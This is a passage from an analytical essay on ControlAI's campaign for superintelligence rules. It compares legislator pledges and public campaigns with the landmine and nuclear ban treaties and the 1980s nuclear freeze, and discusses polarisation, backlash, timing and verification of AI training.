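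**The nuclear ban treaty.** The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) used much the same method from 2007. It worked with governments such as Austria and Mexico, which held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, and 122 countries voted for a ban in July 2017. The nuclear-armed countries boycotted the talks. ICAN also asked individual legislators to pledge to work for their country's accession. In Australia, many Labor politicians signed the pledge, including Anthony Albanese, and in 2018 the party promised to join the treaty if it won government. Three years after Albanese became prime minister in 2022, Australia had not signed the treaty. The pledge had been easy to make in opposition but was hard to keep in government, because Australia's alliance with the United States depends partly on American nuclear weapons.

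The Australian case is the best warning for ControlAI. A backbencher who signs a statement has not yet had to choose between superintelligence rules and good relations with Washington, but a British government would have to.

The two treaties also suggest that campaigners do best when they target governments that can act without the leading powers. A coalition of willing governments on superintelligence would follow the Ottawa example, but most of its members would not be building frontier models. Unlike with landmines, a few smaller countries make things that the leaders cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch machines that produce the most advanced chips. A coalition could in principle use this as leverage. However, the Netherlands has mostly used its export controls in line with American policy, and would use them against the United States only after an extraordinary shock.

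### Polarisation, backlash and timing

Public campaigns can push an issue into party politics. The nuclear freeze had support from both parties in 1982, but Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, endorsed it in 1984 and lost 49 states. After that, few politicians saw it as a winning cause. Recruiting Bannon alongside Rice is a sensible precaution, because the experiments by Guisinger and Saunders suggest that messages with a party label polarise people. That balance will be harder to maintain if AI spending in the next election favours one party. Briefing legislators carries less of this risk as long as the signers come from several parties. The Conservative Environment Network recruited from only one party, and its membership fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election.

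Opponents can also use a movement's members to discredit it. In 1982 Reagan suggested that foreign agents had helped to stir up the nuclear freeze movement. AI campaigners face a similar risk. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man once associated with Stop AI, a group that blockades company buildings. The group said it was committed to non-violence and had already broken with him, but one such incident can make a minister reluctant to meet anyone who protests against AI companies.

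Signatures can also take the place of action by letting a campaign report progress and a politician feel that the matter is settled. The simplest safeguard is to ask for something harder each time, as ControlAI has done by moving from a statement to an amendment and then a bill. Each harder request drew fewer names, except that the September letter drew more than the March amendment. That letter came out within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his viral warning.

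The two strategies probably work best in sequence. Public attention to AI has risen suddenly after accidents and resignations. Campaigners cannot schedule these events, but they can have a drafted bill and a group of legislators who understand it ready when one happens. Sobel's amendment was proposed months before the July break-in, like the plans the parent in Kingdon's framework had already drawn up for the crossing. Public campaigns can make the attention last longer, which matters because the government can usually wait out a few bad weeks. They also give backbenchers a reason to defy their party, which briefings rarely do.

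Neither strategy has an obvious counterpart in China, where campaigners cannot organise voters or openly lobby legislators against government policy. The freeze campaign faced the same problem in the Soviet Union, where scientists made more progress than campaigners. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet government had refused foreign monitors for decades, and the instruments helped show that countries could verify a test ban. Nobody can yet measure a distant AI training run in that way. In October Narayan said Britain would explore how its hardware expertise could help outsiders verify what AI developers say about their systems.
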